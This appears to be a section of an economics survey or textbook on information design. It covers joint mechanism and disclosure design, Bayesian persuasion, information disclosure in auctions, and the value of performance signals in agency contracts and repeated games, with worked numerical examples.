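To choose the mechanism and the disclosure policy together, the seller can first find the best mechanism for each posterior μ. That mechanism's revenue Π(μ) then replaces v(μ), and the best disclosure policy comes from the concave closure of Π. Yamashita analyses this two-step problem for public messages. The mechanism can depend on the message but not on information the seller withholds, whereas a calibrated mechanism can depend on the hidden state.

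With one kind of buyer, Π(μ) = 2 + 6μ is linear, so every disclosure policy earns 5 on average. With the earlier mix of collectors and buyers who would pay 2 for either quality, selling to everyone earns 2 at any belief, and selling only to collectors earns 1 + 3μ. Π(μ) is the larger of the two, which is convex, so full disclosure is best.

Π is convex because each selling plan earns an amount that is linear in the belief, and the same plans are available at every belief. Yamashita generalises this reasoning by weighing the flexibility effect, which favours disclosure, against an *implementability effect*. Disclosure adds constraints, so the designer may be able to carry out fewer plans or may have to leave participants more surplus. Without this second effect, full disclosure is optimal.

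He proves that it is absent in a standard class of problems, where participants' payoffs are linear in money and in their chance of getting the good, higher types value the good at least as much as lower ones, and payments are unrestricted. Full disclosure is then optimal if the designer's information is independent of the participants' types and the types are independent of each other. With one participant, it is also optimal if the state and the participant's type are *affiliated*, which roughly means that good news about the state tends to go with higher types.

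The result can fail if good news tends to go with lower types. In Yamashita's example, a buyer values the good at 2 + θt, where the seller can disclose θ and only the buyer knows t. When θ is 1, t is 6 with probability 5/6 and 3 otherwise. When θ is 3, t is 3 with probability 5/6 and 6 otherwise. A buyer with a low t therefore expects a higher θ than a buyer with a high t does, and without disclosure both types value the good at 10. The seller charges 10 and takes the entire surplus. If the seller discloses θ, the low and high types value the good at 5 and 8 when θ is 1, and at 11 and 20 when θ is 3. The best prices are then 8 and 11, and average revenue falls to about 8.83.

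Limits on payments can also make full disclosure suboptimal. Suppose a seller's cost of giving up a good is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and a buyer's value is θ plus a private amount with the same distribution. A designer who knows θ wants to maximise the gains from trade but cannot subsidise the parties. If θ is at least 1, trade is always efficient, and a price of 1 always achieves it. If θ is a little below 1 and everyone knows it, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no mechanism without a subsidy achieves every efficient trade.

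For instance, when θ is 0.9 and both parties know it, the best such mechanism loses about 6% of trades and produces an average surplus of 0.892. Trading every time would produce 0.900, even though a few of the trades would be inefficient. If θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, the designer can achieve this by hiding which it is. Even the buyer with the lowest value then expects the good to be worth 1, so both sides accept a price of 1. Yamashita proves that, under regularity conditions on the distributions, some concealment of this kind beats full disclosure whenever the possible values of θ lie on both sides of the threshold above which trade is efficient for every buyer and seller.

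If θ is uniform on [−1, 3], concealing everything is not optimal either. The best policy discloses θ when it is below 1/3 and otherwise reveals only that it is above 1/3. When θ is low, many possible trades are wasteful, so the rules need to depend on θ.

More generally, when the designer's payoff depends only on the expected state, Yamashita shows that an optimal policy can fully disclose some ranges of the state and, within each of the others, announce one of at most two lower bounds. A certifier could do this by running pass-or-fail tests and announcing one of the passes at random. Under such a policy, a seller whose payoff rises with expected quality would gain nothing by secretly lowering a sample's quality, if the seller could lower it but not raise it.

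### Choosing what buyers learn about their own tastes

In Yamashita's model, the designer sees the same message as everyone else, as when a certifier publishes a report. With a free trial, by contrast, only the buyer learns how much she likes the product, so prices cannot depend directly on what she learned. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) develops a framework for this case. A seller has a fixed stock of goods of different qualities, and a buyer's payoff is her value times the quality she gets, minus the price.

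They describe buyers and goods by rank, with t running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. V(t) is the value of the buyer at rank t, and Q(t) is the quality of the good at rank t. After the seller has chosen what buyers learn, W(t) is the expected value of the buyer at rank t. After the seller has chosen a menu, X(t) is the expected quality that this buyer receives. Average revenue is then

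R(W, X) = X(0) W(0) + ∫ (1 − t) W(t) dX(t).

The menu offers increasing levels of quality. At rank t, the price of additional quality is W(t) per unit, the most that the buyer at that rank would pay, and the fraction 1 − t of buyers ranked above her also pay this price for that increment.

By Blackwell's theorem, the seller can produce any W that comes from averaging values in V without changing the overall mean. The seller can also produce any X that comes from averaging qualities in Q, by selling lotteries over goods, or from throwing goods away. The choice of W does not restrict the choice of X, or the reverse. Since R is linear in W for a fixed X, and linear in X for a fixed W, each problem alone can be solved by concave closure.

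Suppose first that the menu is fixed, so that the better goods always go to the buyers with the higher expected values. Bergemann and colleagues show that the seller's best disclosure then depends on the *hazard rate* of quality, which is the density of goods at a given quality divided by the share of goods that are better. The seller should tell buyers nothing if the hazard rate rises with quality and everything if it falls. When all goods are identical, for example, everyone pays the lowest expected value, so the seller wants all expected values to be equal. When a few goods are far better than the rest, matching them to the buyers who value them most is worth the surplus the seller gives up.

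Solving the two problems separately can give a worse result than solving them together. Suppose values and qualities are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so V(t) = Q(t) = t.

| What the seller chooses | Best choice | Revenue | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu, when buyers know their values | Exclude the lower half and match the rest by rank | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| The information, when goods go out by rank | Tell buyers nothing | 0.250 | 0 |
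| Both | Tell buyers only whether they are in the top two-thirds, and sell those buyers one average quality | 0.296 | 0 |

A seller who simply combined the first two answers, telling buyers nothing and selling only the better half of the goods, would earn 0.1875, less than from either answer alone.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the joint optimum always puts buyers into groups and never fully discloses values over any range. Suppose the seller pools a narrow range of buyers, giving them all the same information and the same average quality. Some goods no longer go to the right buyers, but this loss is proportional to the cube of the range's width. Pooling also raises the price of the step up to that quality, because the buyer at the bottom of the range now expects to have the group's average value. Everyone above her pays the higher price too, so the gain is proportional to the square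 of the width and exceeds the loss when the range is narrow. In the even example, pooling the ranks from 0.6 to 0.7 loses at most 0.00017 and gains 0.001.

When values and qualities are both t⁴, optimizing only the menu excludes the lowest four-fifths of buyers and matches the rest by rank. Optimizing only the information reveals every value up to about the 60th percentile. Optimizing both produces two groups. Some pooling remains optimal even when buyers can have only finitely many values, as long as the distribution has at least as much entropy as eight equally likely values.

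### Receivers with private types

So far the seller has chosen one source of information for all buyers. The seller could instead offer a menu of sources and let each buyer choose one, or equivalently ask each buyer for her type and tailor the message to her answer.

Suppose the price is again fixed at 6, and half of all buyers can do their own repairs, so they value every good 2.5 more than the others do. These repairers buy if the probability of High is at least 1/4. If the seller could recognise them, it would tell them nothing and sell to them every time. It would use the usual persuasion policy on the other buyers and sell to them three times in four, for an average revenue of 5.25 per buyer. But repairers lose 1.5 on a Low good, so they would pretend to be ordinary buyers to get the seller's advice about quality.

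If all buyers get the same information, v(μ) is 0 when μ is below 1/4, 3 when μ is at least 1/4 but below 2/3, and 6 when μ is 2/3 or above. The concave closure of v at the prior is 4.8. The seller achieves this by recommending 80% of High goods and 40% of Low ones, so the probability of High is 2/3 for recommended goods and 1/4 for the others. Repairers buy everything, and ordinary buyers buy only the 60% of goods that the seller recommends.

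Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that a single source can achieve everything a menu of sources can if the receiver has two actions, payoffs are linear in the state, and her type is independent of the state. Let r be the expected value of the state at which a type is just willing to act, and let U(r) be that type's average gain under the menu. Every option on the menu gives a gain that is linear in r, and each type picks the best one, so U is convex. It also lies between the gain with no information and the gain with full information.

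The slope of U at r is minus the probability that type r acts, so 1 + U′(r) never falls as r rises, and it ends at 1. We can therefore treat it as the cumulative distribution of the receiver's expected state under a single source. Because U is never above the gain from full information, Blackwell's theorem implies that a source with this distribution exists. When every type sees this source's messages, each type acts as often as it did under the menu.

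Kolotilin and colleagues also study a simple form of this source, *upper censorship*, which reveals every state below a threshold and pools all the states above it. They show that it is optimal for every prior, and for any fixed weight the sender puts on the receiver's welfare, if and only if the density of types is log-concave, as it is for many common distributions. They apply this to a government that can shut down media outlets. Each outlet endorses the government if the state is above the outlet's standard and criticises it otherwise. The best policy keeps the outlets with the lowest standards and closes the others. Since menus add nothing, the government would not gain by assigning people to different outlets.

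According to *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2023), Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya (2019) extended part of this result to two-action problems in which payoffs need not be linear. In these problems, menus can produce some outcomes that a single source cannot, but the designer never needs a menu to achieve their best outcome.

Menus matter once the receiver has more than two actions. With two actions, each type needs to know only whether the expected state is above one threshold. With three actions, there are two thresholds, and a single source detailed enough for every type may reveal more to each type than the designer wants. Candogan and Strack prove that a designer who uses one source for every type can always get at least 1/n of the best possible payoff, where n is the number of types, and sometimes no more.

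They also describe the best menu when payoffs are linear in the state. For each type, the designer divides the range of states into sets and recommends one action for each set. The smallest intervals containing any two of these sets are either nested or don't overlap. The result extends to several participants, such as competing firms with private production costs, with one division for each combination of types.

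Private information can also hurt the person who has it, because the sender adapts to it. In an example from Kolotilin's *Optimal information disclosure* (2018), a school grades a student who is good with probability 0.2. An employer gains 1 from hiring a good student and loses 1 from hiring a bad one, so it hires if it believes the student is good with probability at least 1/2. The employer also interviews the student, and the interview is correct with probability p.

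When the interview is correct with probability p = 0.7, the school does best with a top grade strong enough to persuade an employer even after a bad interview. The employer hires 29% of the time and gains 0.114 on average. When p is 0.75, the school does better by giving a weaker grade to many more students and relying on good interviews. Hiring rises to 30%, but the employer's average gain falls to 0, because a student with that grade and a good interview is as likely to be bad as good. Kolotilin concludes that unreliable interviews may benefit employers by giving schools a reason to disclose more.

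### Limits on what a persuader may measure

*Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies when limiting what an experimenter can reveal improves the information that reaches a decision maker. A designer who values information sets an upper limit on what the experimenter can reveal. The experimenter wants the decision maker to act and can choose any source the limit allows, including any garbling of it. Regulators set such limits when they decide which tests a firm may use, as do courts when they decide which evidence a prosecutor may present.

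A limit can help the designer only if it is Blackwell-incomparable to the policy the experimenter would choose without one. If the limit is more informative than that policy, the experimenter garbles it back to that policy. If it is less informative, every policy available to the experimenter is also less informative, and the designer is worse off.

To see how a limit can help, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a customer buys if its expected quality is at least that of her best alternative, which only she knows. Let the probability that the alternative is worse than m be 3m² − 2m³, which is S-shaped because middling alternatives are the most common. Without a limit, the seller uses upper censorship, revealing qualities below 1/4 and pooling the rest at an average of 5/8. The customer buys 52.6% of the time and gains 0.127 on average compared with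 always taking her alternative.

Now suppose a regulator allows only a pass-or-fail test with a pass mark of 1/3. Products that pass have an average quality of 2/3, and products that fail have an average of 1/6. The seller would like to pass some products just below the mark, but can no longer tell them apart from the worst ones. Passing a random selection of failures would lower the value of a pass too much, so the seller reports the result honestly. The customer learns less about the worst products and more about the rest. She buys 51.9% of the time, and her average gain rises to 0.133.

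Bilotta and colleagues prove that when the experimenter's payoff is S-shaped and persuasion would reveal something, some limit always helps. The limits worth considering take the form of *double censorship*, which reveals the lowest states, pools a middle range and pools the top range separately. Shrinking the top range requires widening the middle one. Compared with unrestricted persuasion, adding a very small middle range causes only a second-order loss of information, while the smaller top range brings a first-order gain.

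However, incomparability is not enough, because no limit on the experimenter helps the decision maker if the experimenter knows exactly what it takes to make them act. Suppose the price is 6 and a regulator allows only an inspector who is right with probability 0.7, whose reports are incomparable to the seller's persuasion policy. The seller would relabel as "good" one in eleven of the goods the inspector labelled "poor", so that goods labelled "good" were worth exactly 6 on average. Sales would fall from 75% to about 55% of goods, and the buyer's average gain would still be 0.

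## Auctions: what disclosure does to bids and revenue

When several buyers compete for an item, their bids set the price, so the seller's disclosure affects revenue through the bids. In a second-price auction, it is optimal under every disclosure policy for a bidder to bid the value she expects the item to have for her after reading her message. This assumes that bidders maximise expected profit, that each cares only about what the item is worth to her, and that her message concerns only her own value. Let w be that expected value and b the highest rival bid. Winning gains her w − b on average, and a bid of w wins exactly when that gain is positive. Bidding w is therefore best whatever her rivals know or do.

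The bidding rule stays the same, but a new message can change w, and with it the bid, the winner and the price. Suppose a painting is worth 2 or 8 to each bidder, with equal probability and independently across bidders. If the seller discloses nothing, everybody bids 5 and the price is 5. If each bidder learns her own value, the price is 8 when at least two of them value the painting at 8, and 2 otherwise.

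| Bidders | Price if nobody learns anything | Average price if each learns her value | Winner's average value if each learns hers | Bidders' total gain if each learns hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.125 | 7.625 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.875 | 7.81 | 0.94 |

Disclosure improves the match between painting and owner, because without it the auction picks the winner at random. It also lets the winner keep the gap between her value and the runner-up's. With two bidders, better matching adds 1.5 to the winner's average value but the bidders keep 3, so the seller loses. With five, matching adds 2.81 and the bidders keep only 0.94, because the winner usually faces another bidder with a value of 8, so the seller gains.

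In the special case of two bidders, the price is the lower of their expected values, and this minimum is a concave function of them. By Jensen's inequality, making disclosure more informative in the Blackwell order never raises the average price.

### News that matters to everyone

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, concluded that the seller should publish everything in a different kind of auction, where the same facts matter to all bidders and each has a private estimate. Drilling rights and a painting of doubtful authenticity are examples of items sold this way. Milgrom and Weber assume that bidders are risk-neutral and symmetric, meaning that each bidder's value depends in the same way on her own estimate, the others' estimates and the facts. They also assume that her value never falls when one of these rises, and that all these quantities are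 affiliated, so they tend to be high or low together.

Winning such an auction is bad news about the item's value, because it means the other bidders made lower estimates. In equilibrium, each bidder allows for this by bidding what the item would be worth if her strongest rival's estimate equaled her own.

Suppose an item is worth the same to two bidders, either 2 or 8 with equal probability, and each has her own inspector, who is right three times in four. A bidder whose report is "good" bids 7.4, the item's expected value after two "good" reports, and one whose report is "poor" bids 2.6, its expected value after two "poor" reports. The average price is 4.1, which is 0.9 less than the item's average value. The bidders make this gain only when their reports differ, because the winner then pays 2.6 for an item worth 5 on average.

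If the seller publishes a third report, also right three times in four, a bidder whose own report is "poor" bids 3.5 when the public report is "good" and about 2.21 when it is "poor". When her rival's report is also "poor", the public report is "good" only 30% of the time, and her bid still averages 2.6. When her rival's report is "good", the public report is "good" half the time, and her bid averages 2.86. The rival wins in this second case, the only case in which a winner used to profit, and now pays more on average. The average price rises to about 4.20, and it would rise to 5 if the seller published the true quality.

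By the *linkage principle*, public news raises the average price because it ties the price to facts that tend to move with the winner's own estimate. Milgrom and Weber prove that no other reporting policy, such as censoring bad news or adding noise, gives a higher average price than full reporting. Whatever the seller has reported, the remaining uncertainty is still affiliated, so reporting the rest raises the average price again. The result holds for first-price, second-price and English (ascending) auctions. With a reserve price, good news attracts more bidders and bad news drives some away, so the seller has to adjust the reserve to the news.

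In these auctions, a bidder's profit depends more on whether her information is private than on how accurate it is. Milgrom and Weber show that a bidder who joins a second-price auction with only a garbled copy of another bidder's estimate cannot profit, however accurate the copy is.

The linkage principle requires news to move everybody's value in the same direction. Suppose instead that one bidder values a landscape at 8 and a portrait at 2, another has the opposite tastes, and neither knows which kind of painting is for sale. Both bid 5. If the seller announces the subject, one bids 8, the other bids 2, and the price falls to 2. With two bidders of each taste, the same announcement raises the price from 5 to 8. *Revealing information in auctions* (Board 2009) uses the term *allocation effect* for this change in who values the item most. The effect lowers the seller's revenue when there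 are two bidders and tends to raise it when there are many.

### Revealing low values and pooling high ones

The seller can also disclose values only partially. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, study second-price auctions in which bidders start with no private information, all face the same disclosure policy, and receive independent messages about their own values. The revenue-maximising policy is again upper censorship, which here tells each bidder her value if it is low and otherwise only that it is high.

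The seller loses little by telling a low-value bidder what her value is, because she seldom wins by much. A high-value bidder often wins by a wide margin. If the seller gives her the same signal as other high-value bidders, she faces rivals who bid exactly what she does.

With three bidders, the seller should reveal the bottom quarter of values and pool the rest. In the painting example, half of the bidders whose value is 2 learn it, and everyone else expects a value of 6. The average price rises from 5 to 5.375. The same messages maximize sales to a single buyer at a fixed price of 6. With four bidders, the cutoff is at about the 46th percentile, and the average price is only slightly higher than under full disclosure (6.14 against 6.125). With five, the cutoff is at about the 58th percentile, so the pool contains only bidders with a value of 8, which amounts to full disclosure.

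To find the cutoff, let S(q) be the probability that the second-highest bidder ranks at or below the fraction q of the distribution. With N bidders,

S(q) = N q^(N−1) (1 − q) + q^N.

Suppose the seller lowers the cutoff slightly from q, by dq. With probability S′(q)dq, the second-highest bidder has just entered the pool, and the price rises from her own value to the pool's average. With probability 1 − S(q), she was in the pool already, and the price falls because the pool's average has dropped. That drop is the same gap between the pool's average and the value at the cutoff, multiplied by dq/(1 − q). At the best cutoff the gain equals the loss, the gap cancels, and

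S′(q)(1 − q) = 1 − S(q).

The distribution of values does not appear in this equation, so the best cutoff depends only on the number of bidders. With three bidders, the equation becomes 6q = 1 + 2q, so q = 1/4. The optimal reserve price, by contrast, depends on the distribution but not on the number of bidders. The average number of bidders in the pool is 2 in a two-bidder auction and 2.25 in a three-bidder auction, and it approaches 1.79 as the number of bidders grows.

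Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern when the seller has several identical units. A fixed reserve price can add a second pool, which raises some bidders' expected values from just below the reserve to exactly the reserve. Bidders would prefer the reverse policy, which reveals high values and pools low ones. With four bidders in the painting example, telling only two-thirds of the bidders with a value of 8 what their value is raises the bidders' total gain from 1.5 to about 1.78, because the remaining third bid 3.5 instead of 8.

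The pattern also holds when bidders already know a range that contains their value. According to *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026), a seller facing two bidders should disclose nothing more. With more bidders, the seller should reveal low values and pool high ones within each range, which can mean revealing everything in the lowest ranges and nothing in the highest.

All these policies keep each bidder's message separate from her rivals' values. Without that restriction, a rival's bid can reveal information about a bidder's own value, so bidding her expected value may stop being optimal. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* that the seller can then take the whole surplus in one equilibrium, even if the messages are statistically independent. With two bidders for the painting, the whole surplus is 6.5, compared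 with revenue of 5 under the best policy that keeps messages separate from rivals' values. Bidders in this equilibrium may be indifferent between several bids, but a small change to the messages makes each bid strictly best and costs the seller almost nothing.

### Bidders who can check for themselves

*Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, 2026) lets bidders in the second-price model gather their own information after reading the seller's message. For example, a collector told only that a painting is probably to her taste may pay for an appraisal. Each bidder chooses a probability e of learning her value exactly, at a cost that rises at an increasing rate with e. She still bids her expected value, but the seller's message alone no longer determines it.

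Suppose two bidders compete for the painting and checking costs 0.03e². If the seller discloses nothing, each bidder checks with probability of about 0.96, and the average price drops from 5 to 3.50, almost exactly the price under full disclosure. The seller does slightly better, at 3.515, by sending each bidder a report that is right 98% of the time, because bidders who receive a report check only half as often as those who don't.

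Suppose three bidders have values that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If no one checks, revealing the bottom quarter of values and pooling the rest gives an average price of 0.553, against 0.5 under full disclosure. If checking costs e²/100, everyone in that pool checks for certain and the average price falls back to 0.5. The best policy with a single pool at the top starts the pool at about 0.66 and earns less than 0.50293. Tian finds a policy that earns more than 0.50348 by revealing values below 0.44 and splitting the rest into two pools at 0.75. Bidders have less to learn in narrower pools, so they check less than half the time instead of about two-thirds. The gain is small, but it proves that revealing low values and putting all high values in one pool is not always optimal when bidders can check. In the painting example with five or more bidders, full disclosure remains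 best whatever checking costs.

### First-price auctions: new information, new bids

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she wants to bid only as much as she needs to win, and her best bid depends on what her rivals know. Suppose two bidders know nothing about their values for the painting and both bid 5. If the seller tells only the first bidder her value, the second should stop bidding 5, even though she has learned nothing about the painting. If she bids just above 2, she beats a rival whose value is 2 and gains about 1.5 on average. In a second-price auction, she would still bid 5.

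The number of rivals also affects bids. In the earlier first-price example, with values between 0 and 100, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40 against one rival and two-thirds of her value, or 53.3, against two. If the seller stops publishing the number and she thinks one rival and two are equally likely, she bids about 45.9. This is slightly below the midpoint of her old bids because she is more likely to win against one rival, and only the cases in which she wins affect what she pays.

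Hiding the number of bidders merges two messages to which a bidder responded differently, so the old equilibrium is not preserved. A new one replaces it, with a different price for each number of bidders. Her average payment, counting zero when she loses, is about 33.1 whether or not the number is disclosed, and the seller's average revenue is also the same.

That equality depends on risk-neutral bidders with independent values. In 1987, Preston McAfee and John McMillan, and separately Steven Matthews, studied bidders who dislike risk. If such bidders do not come to dislike risk more as they get richer, hiding the number of bidders raises the average price. The winner then pays the same amount however many rivals she has, and she will pay a little more on average for that certainty.

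Publishing the number of bidders also gives the seller a reason to invent some. In an auction with two real bidders, a fake third would raise the bid of someone with a value of 80 from 40 to 53.3. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Haoyuan Zeng, 2026) studies auctions in which the number of buyers is random and anybody can create fake identities at no cost. Among auctions that hide the number, essentially only the first-price auction with the usual optimal reserve price maximises revenue, never leaves a buyer with a loss, and gives neither the seller nor the buyers a reason to create fake identities. No auction that publishes the number has all three properties.

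Bidders' information also affects which auction format earns more. Under Milgrom and Weber's assumptions, the average price in a second-price auction is at least as high as in a first-price auction. Tian's *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) shows that this ranking can reverse when bidders must acquire their own information, because the format changes how much they choose to learn.

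### Information that the seller never sees

A private viewing works like a free trial, because the dealer does not find out whether the visitor liked the painting.

Suppose the seller lets the first of two bidders view the painting and offers it to her at 8. If she refuses, the seller offers it at 5 to the second bidder, who has not seen it. The first accepts half the time, so average revenue is 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 5 = 6.5. This equals the painting's average value to whichever bidder likes it more, while the best second-price auction with separate messages earns 5. The seller learns about the first bidder's taste only from whether she accepts.

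Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2007), in *Information Structures in Optimal Auctions*, prove that, in general, a seller who chooses both the bidders' information and the selling rules maximizes revenue by letting each bidder learn only which of finitely many ranges contains her value. The ranges differ between bidders, and the seller can achieve the maximum revenue with a sequence of exclusive take-it-or-leave-it offers.

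The seller can also earn 6.5 by charging an entry fee. Both bidders pay 1.5 before either has seen the painting, then view it and bid in a second-price auction. Each expects to gain 1.5 from the auction, so each is willing to pay the fee, and the seller collects 3 in fees and 3.5 from the sale. The seller has to charge the fee before the viewing, because a bidder who already knew that her value was 2 would not pay it.

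In 2007, Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes solved the harder problem in which bidders arrive with some private information. Each bidder first buys a *price premium* from a menu, on which smaller premiums cost more. The seller then lets everyone learn as much as possible and holds a second-price auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid plus her own premium. Under their conditions, the seller earns as much as if it could see the new information, so bidders profit only from what they knew at the start. Hao Li and Xianwen Shi showed in 2017 that a seller with a single buyer can sometimes earn more by letting different types of buyer learn different amounts.

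## Signals about conduct and the timing of feedback

In the auctions, bidders received information before they acted. An employer who checks a worker's output receives it after the worker has acted, and can make pay depend on it. Telling participants less before they act removes reasons to deviate, but an employer who knows less about what the worker did has less information on which to base rewards and punishments. Finer signals about conduct therefore make more behaviour enforceable.

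Suppose working rather than shirking lowers a worker's payoff by 1. Her employer cannot watch her but gets a signal, which is bad with probability 0.2 if she works and 0.6 if she shirks. If a bad signal brings a penalty P, shirking raises her expected penalty by 0.4P, so she works as long as P is at least 2.5. Even when she works, the smallest such penalty gives her an expected loss of 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per period. Suppose also that the penalty benefits neither of them, as when a lost bonus goes to charity. An employer who kept the money, and who alone saw the signal, would always report a bad one. The worker's expected loss of 0.5 is then also their joint loss.

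A finer signal is bad with probability 0.1 after effort and 0.7 after shirking. It needs a penalty of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the expected loss falls to about 0.17. The coarser signal is a garbling of this one. A clerk can produce it by copying "bad" correctly with probability 0.8 and changing "good" to "bad" with probability 2/15:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 2/15 = 0.2 after effort,

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 2/15 = 0.6 after shirking.

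With the finer signal, the employer could imitate the coarser one by charging the average penalty that the clerk's copy would have led to, which is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 after "bad" and 2/15 × 2.5 = 1/3 after "good". The worker would still expect to lose 0.5 if she worked and 1.5 if she shirked. Reducing both penalties by 1/3 does not change her incentives, and it lowers her expected loss if she works to 0.17.

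A better signal also helps when penalties are capped. If the employer's harshest penalty is dismissal from a job worth 2 to the worker, the finer signal can enforce effort but the coarser one cannot.

### Which signals are worth paying on

If a worker does not mind risk and can bear any penalty, the expected loss from a signal of this kind depends only on L, the probability of "bad" after shirking divided by its probability after effort. The loss is 1/(L − 1), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 3 and 0.17 for a ratio of 7. A signal that is bad 1% of the time after effort and 21% of the time after shirking has a ratio of 21, so its expected loss would be only 0.05, with a penalty of 5. Neither this signal nor the 0.1/0.7 signal is a garbling of the other, so here too, as with Xia's consultant, the ranking of signals for paying people differs from the ranking for making decisions.

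Most workers do mind risk, and a penalty is then costly even if the employer keeps it, because the worker wants compensation for the chance of bad luck. Holmstrom (1979) asked when a contract that already depends on output x should also depend on another signal y that both sides see. He called y informative about the action a unless the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

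If it splits this way, x is a *sufficient statistic*, and someone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using y can make both sides strictly better off than the best contract based on x alone if and only if y is informative. He assumed that the best contract based on x alone leads the agent to a unique action that is not at the edge of the possible range.

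If y is uninformative, the employer can replace pay that varies with y with a fixed amount for each x that gives the worker the same average utility. Her incentives do not change, because her action does not affect y once x is known, and the fixed amount costs less because it carries less risk. If y is informative, the employer can pay slightly more after values of y that effort makes relatively more likely and slightly less after the others. For a very small change, the added risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. So even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. Holmstrom concluded that the most casual supervision can benefit both sides. In one of his examples, a repairman's machine may break down because of a part he has no control over, and his contract should pay him more when that part has failed.

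The clerk's copy is uninformative in this sense if the contract already uses the finer signal. A separate signal with independent errors, which is bad 20% of the time after effort and 60% after shirking, is informative even though it ranks below the finer signal in Blackwell's order. If the employer penalises the worker only when both signals are bad, which happens 2% of the time after effort and 42% after shirking, a penalty of 2.5 is enough to induce effort, and the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.05.

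Holmstrom noted that an informative signal may have no value if contracts must take a simple form, such as a linear one. His result also doesn't show how much a signal is worth. He believed that in general only Blackwell's fineness could compare signals, but Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a criterion that ranks more of them. It uses the likelihood ratio of each signal value, which is the proportional change in its probability when the agent works slightly harder. Under quite general assumptions about the agent's utility, one information system is more efficient than another if the distribution of its likelihood ratios is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This condition is weaker than Blackwell's because it applies to one level of effort at a time, whereas a garbling must use the same rule for every level.

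Both results rely on the *first-order approach*, which checks only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that Holmstrom's principle can fail when this check is not enough. For instance, a signal that detects only slight slackening is useless if the agent's real temptation is to do nothing. The paper's condition is *global informativeness*, which roughly means that the signal helps to distinguish the desired effort from every alternative. Such a signal has positive value except in a negligible set of cases.

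### Long relationships without contracts

People who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a contract, because they can punish a bad signal by cooperating less in future. Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that the set of payoffs they can reach in pure-strategy sequential equilibrium expands when the signal improves in Blackwell's sense. Roughly, this is because players with the better signal can jointly garble it and play as they would with the worse one.

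This result holds for repeated games with public signals, however patient the players are. It can fail in *stochastic games*, where conditions such as demand change over time and may depend on what the players do. Kim and Obara (2025) describe these limits in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games* and prove that, under a condition on the range of payoffs, the result holds again as the players become very patient.

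Their result also covers some signals that Blackwell's order cannot rank. Suppose one signal reads "bad" with probability 0.1 after effort and 0.7 after shirking, but arrives only half the time, and otherwise the players see nothing. A second signal always arrives and reads "bad" with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. The second is not a garbling of the first, because any rule applied to the half-time signal makes "bad" at most 0.3 likelier after shirking than after effort, while the second signal has a difference of 0.4. Enforcing effort with the half-time signal takes a penalty of 3.33 instead of 2.5, but the expected loss is only 0.17 instead of 0.5. Patient players can sustain the larger penalty because they value future payoffs more. Kim and Obara's *weighted garbling* formalises this kind of comparison, in which one signal is better on the occasions that matter.

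Signals about circumstances work differently from signals about conduct. Kim and Obara cite a 2015 result by Kloosterman that a more informative public signal about next period's conditions can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. Suppose, for example, that a worker loses her job after a bad signal, so she works only if she expects the job to be worth at least 2.5 next period. It will be worth 4 or 1.5 with equal probability. If she does not know which, its expected value is 2.75 and she always works. If she learns the value from a forecast, she shirks whenever the job will be worth 1.5. The forecast adds an incentive constraint without making anyone's conduct easier to observe.

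A better signal of performance can also lower effort when the reward is the agent's reputation and no one sets its size. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) studies an agent whose pay equals the market's estimate of their ability. In a version of the paper's example, the agent succeeds with probability 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 after low, medium or high effort, which costs 0, 0.19 or 0.51. A success raises the market's estimate by 2 if the market expects medium effort and by 1 if it expects low or high effort. If the firm publishes every result, medium effort is not an equilibrium, because an agent who gains 2 from a success prefers high effort. High effort is not an equilibrium either, because the gain would then be 1 and the agent would prefer low effort, so only low effort is an equilibrium. If the firm instead hides one success in seven at random, so that the market can't tell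 it from a failure, a success is worth 1.5 on average when the market expects medium effort, and medium effort becomes an equilibrium.

Rodina proves that publishing everything is best, as long as the agent does not randomise, under three conditions: effort makes good results more likely, good results are evidence of higher ability, and results reveal more about ability when the agent works harder. A difficult task that only able people can complete, and only by trying, meets the last condition, but a routine task that everyone completes if they try does not.

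### Telling the worker late

A performance signal that reaches the worker before her next task determines her pay and also gives her information she can act on. The employer wants the signal to be fine for setting pay but coarse as information for the worker.

Suppose the worker has two tasks, and the employer uses the 0.2/0.6 signal for each. With a penalty of 2.5 after each bad signal, the total expected loss is 1. The employer could instead say nothing until the end and then impose a penalty of 12.5 only if both signals were bad. A worker who works twice faces this penalty with probability 0.04, so her expected loss is 0.5. If she shirks once, the probability rises to 0.12, which raises her expected loss by 1, the same as the effort she saves. If she shirks twice, the probability rises to 0.36, which raises her expected loss by 4 and saves her only 2 in effort.

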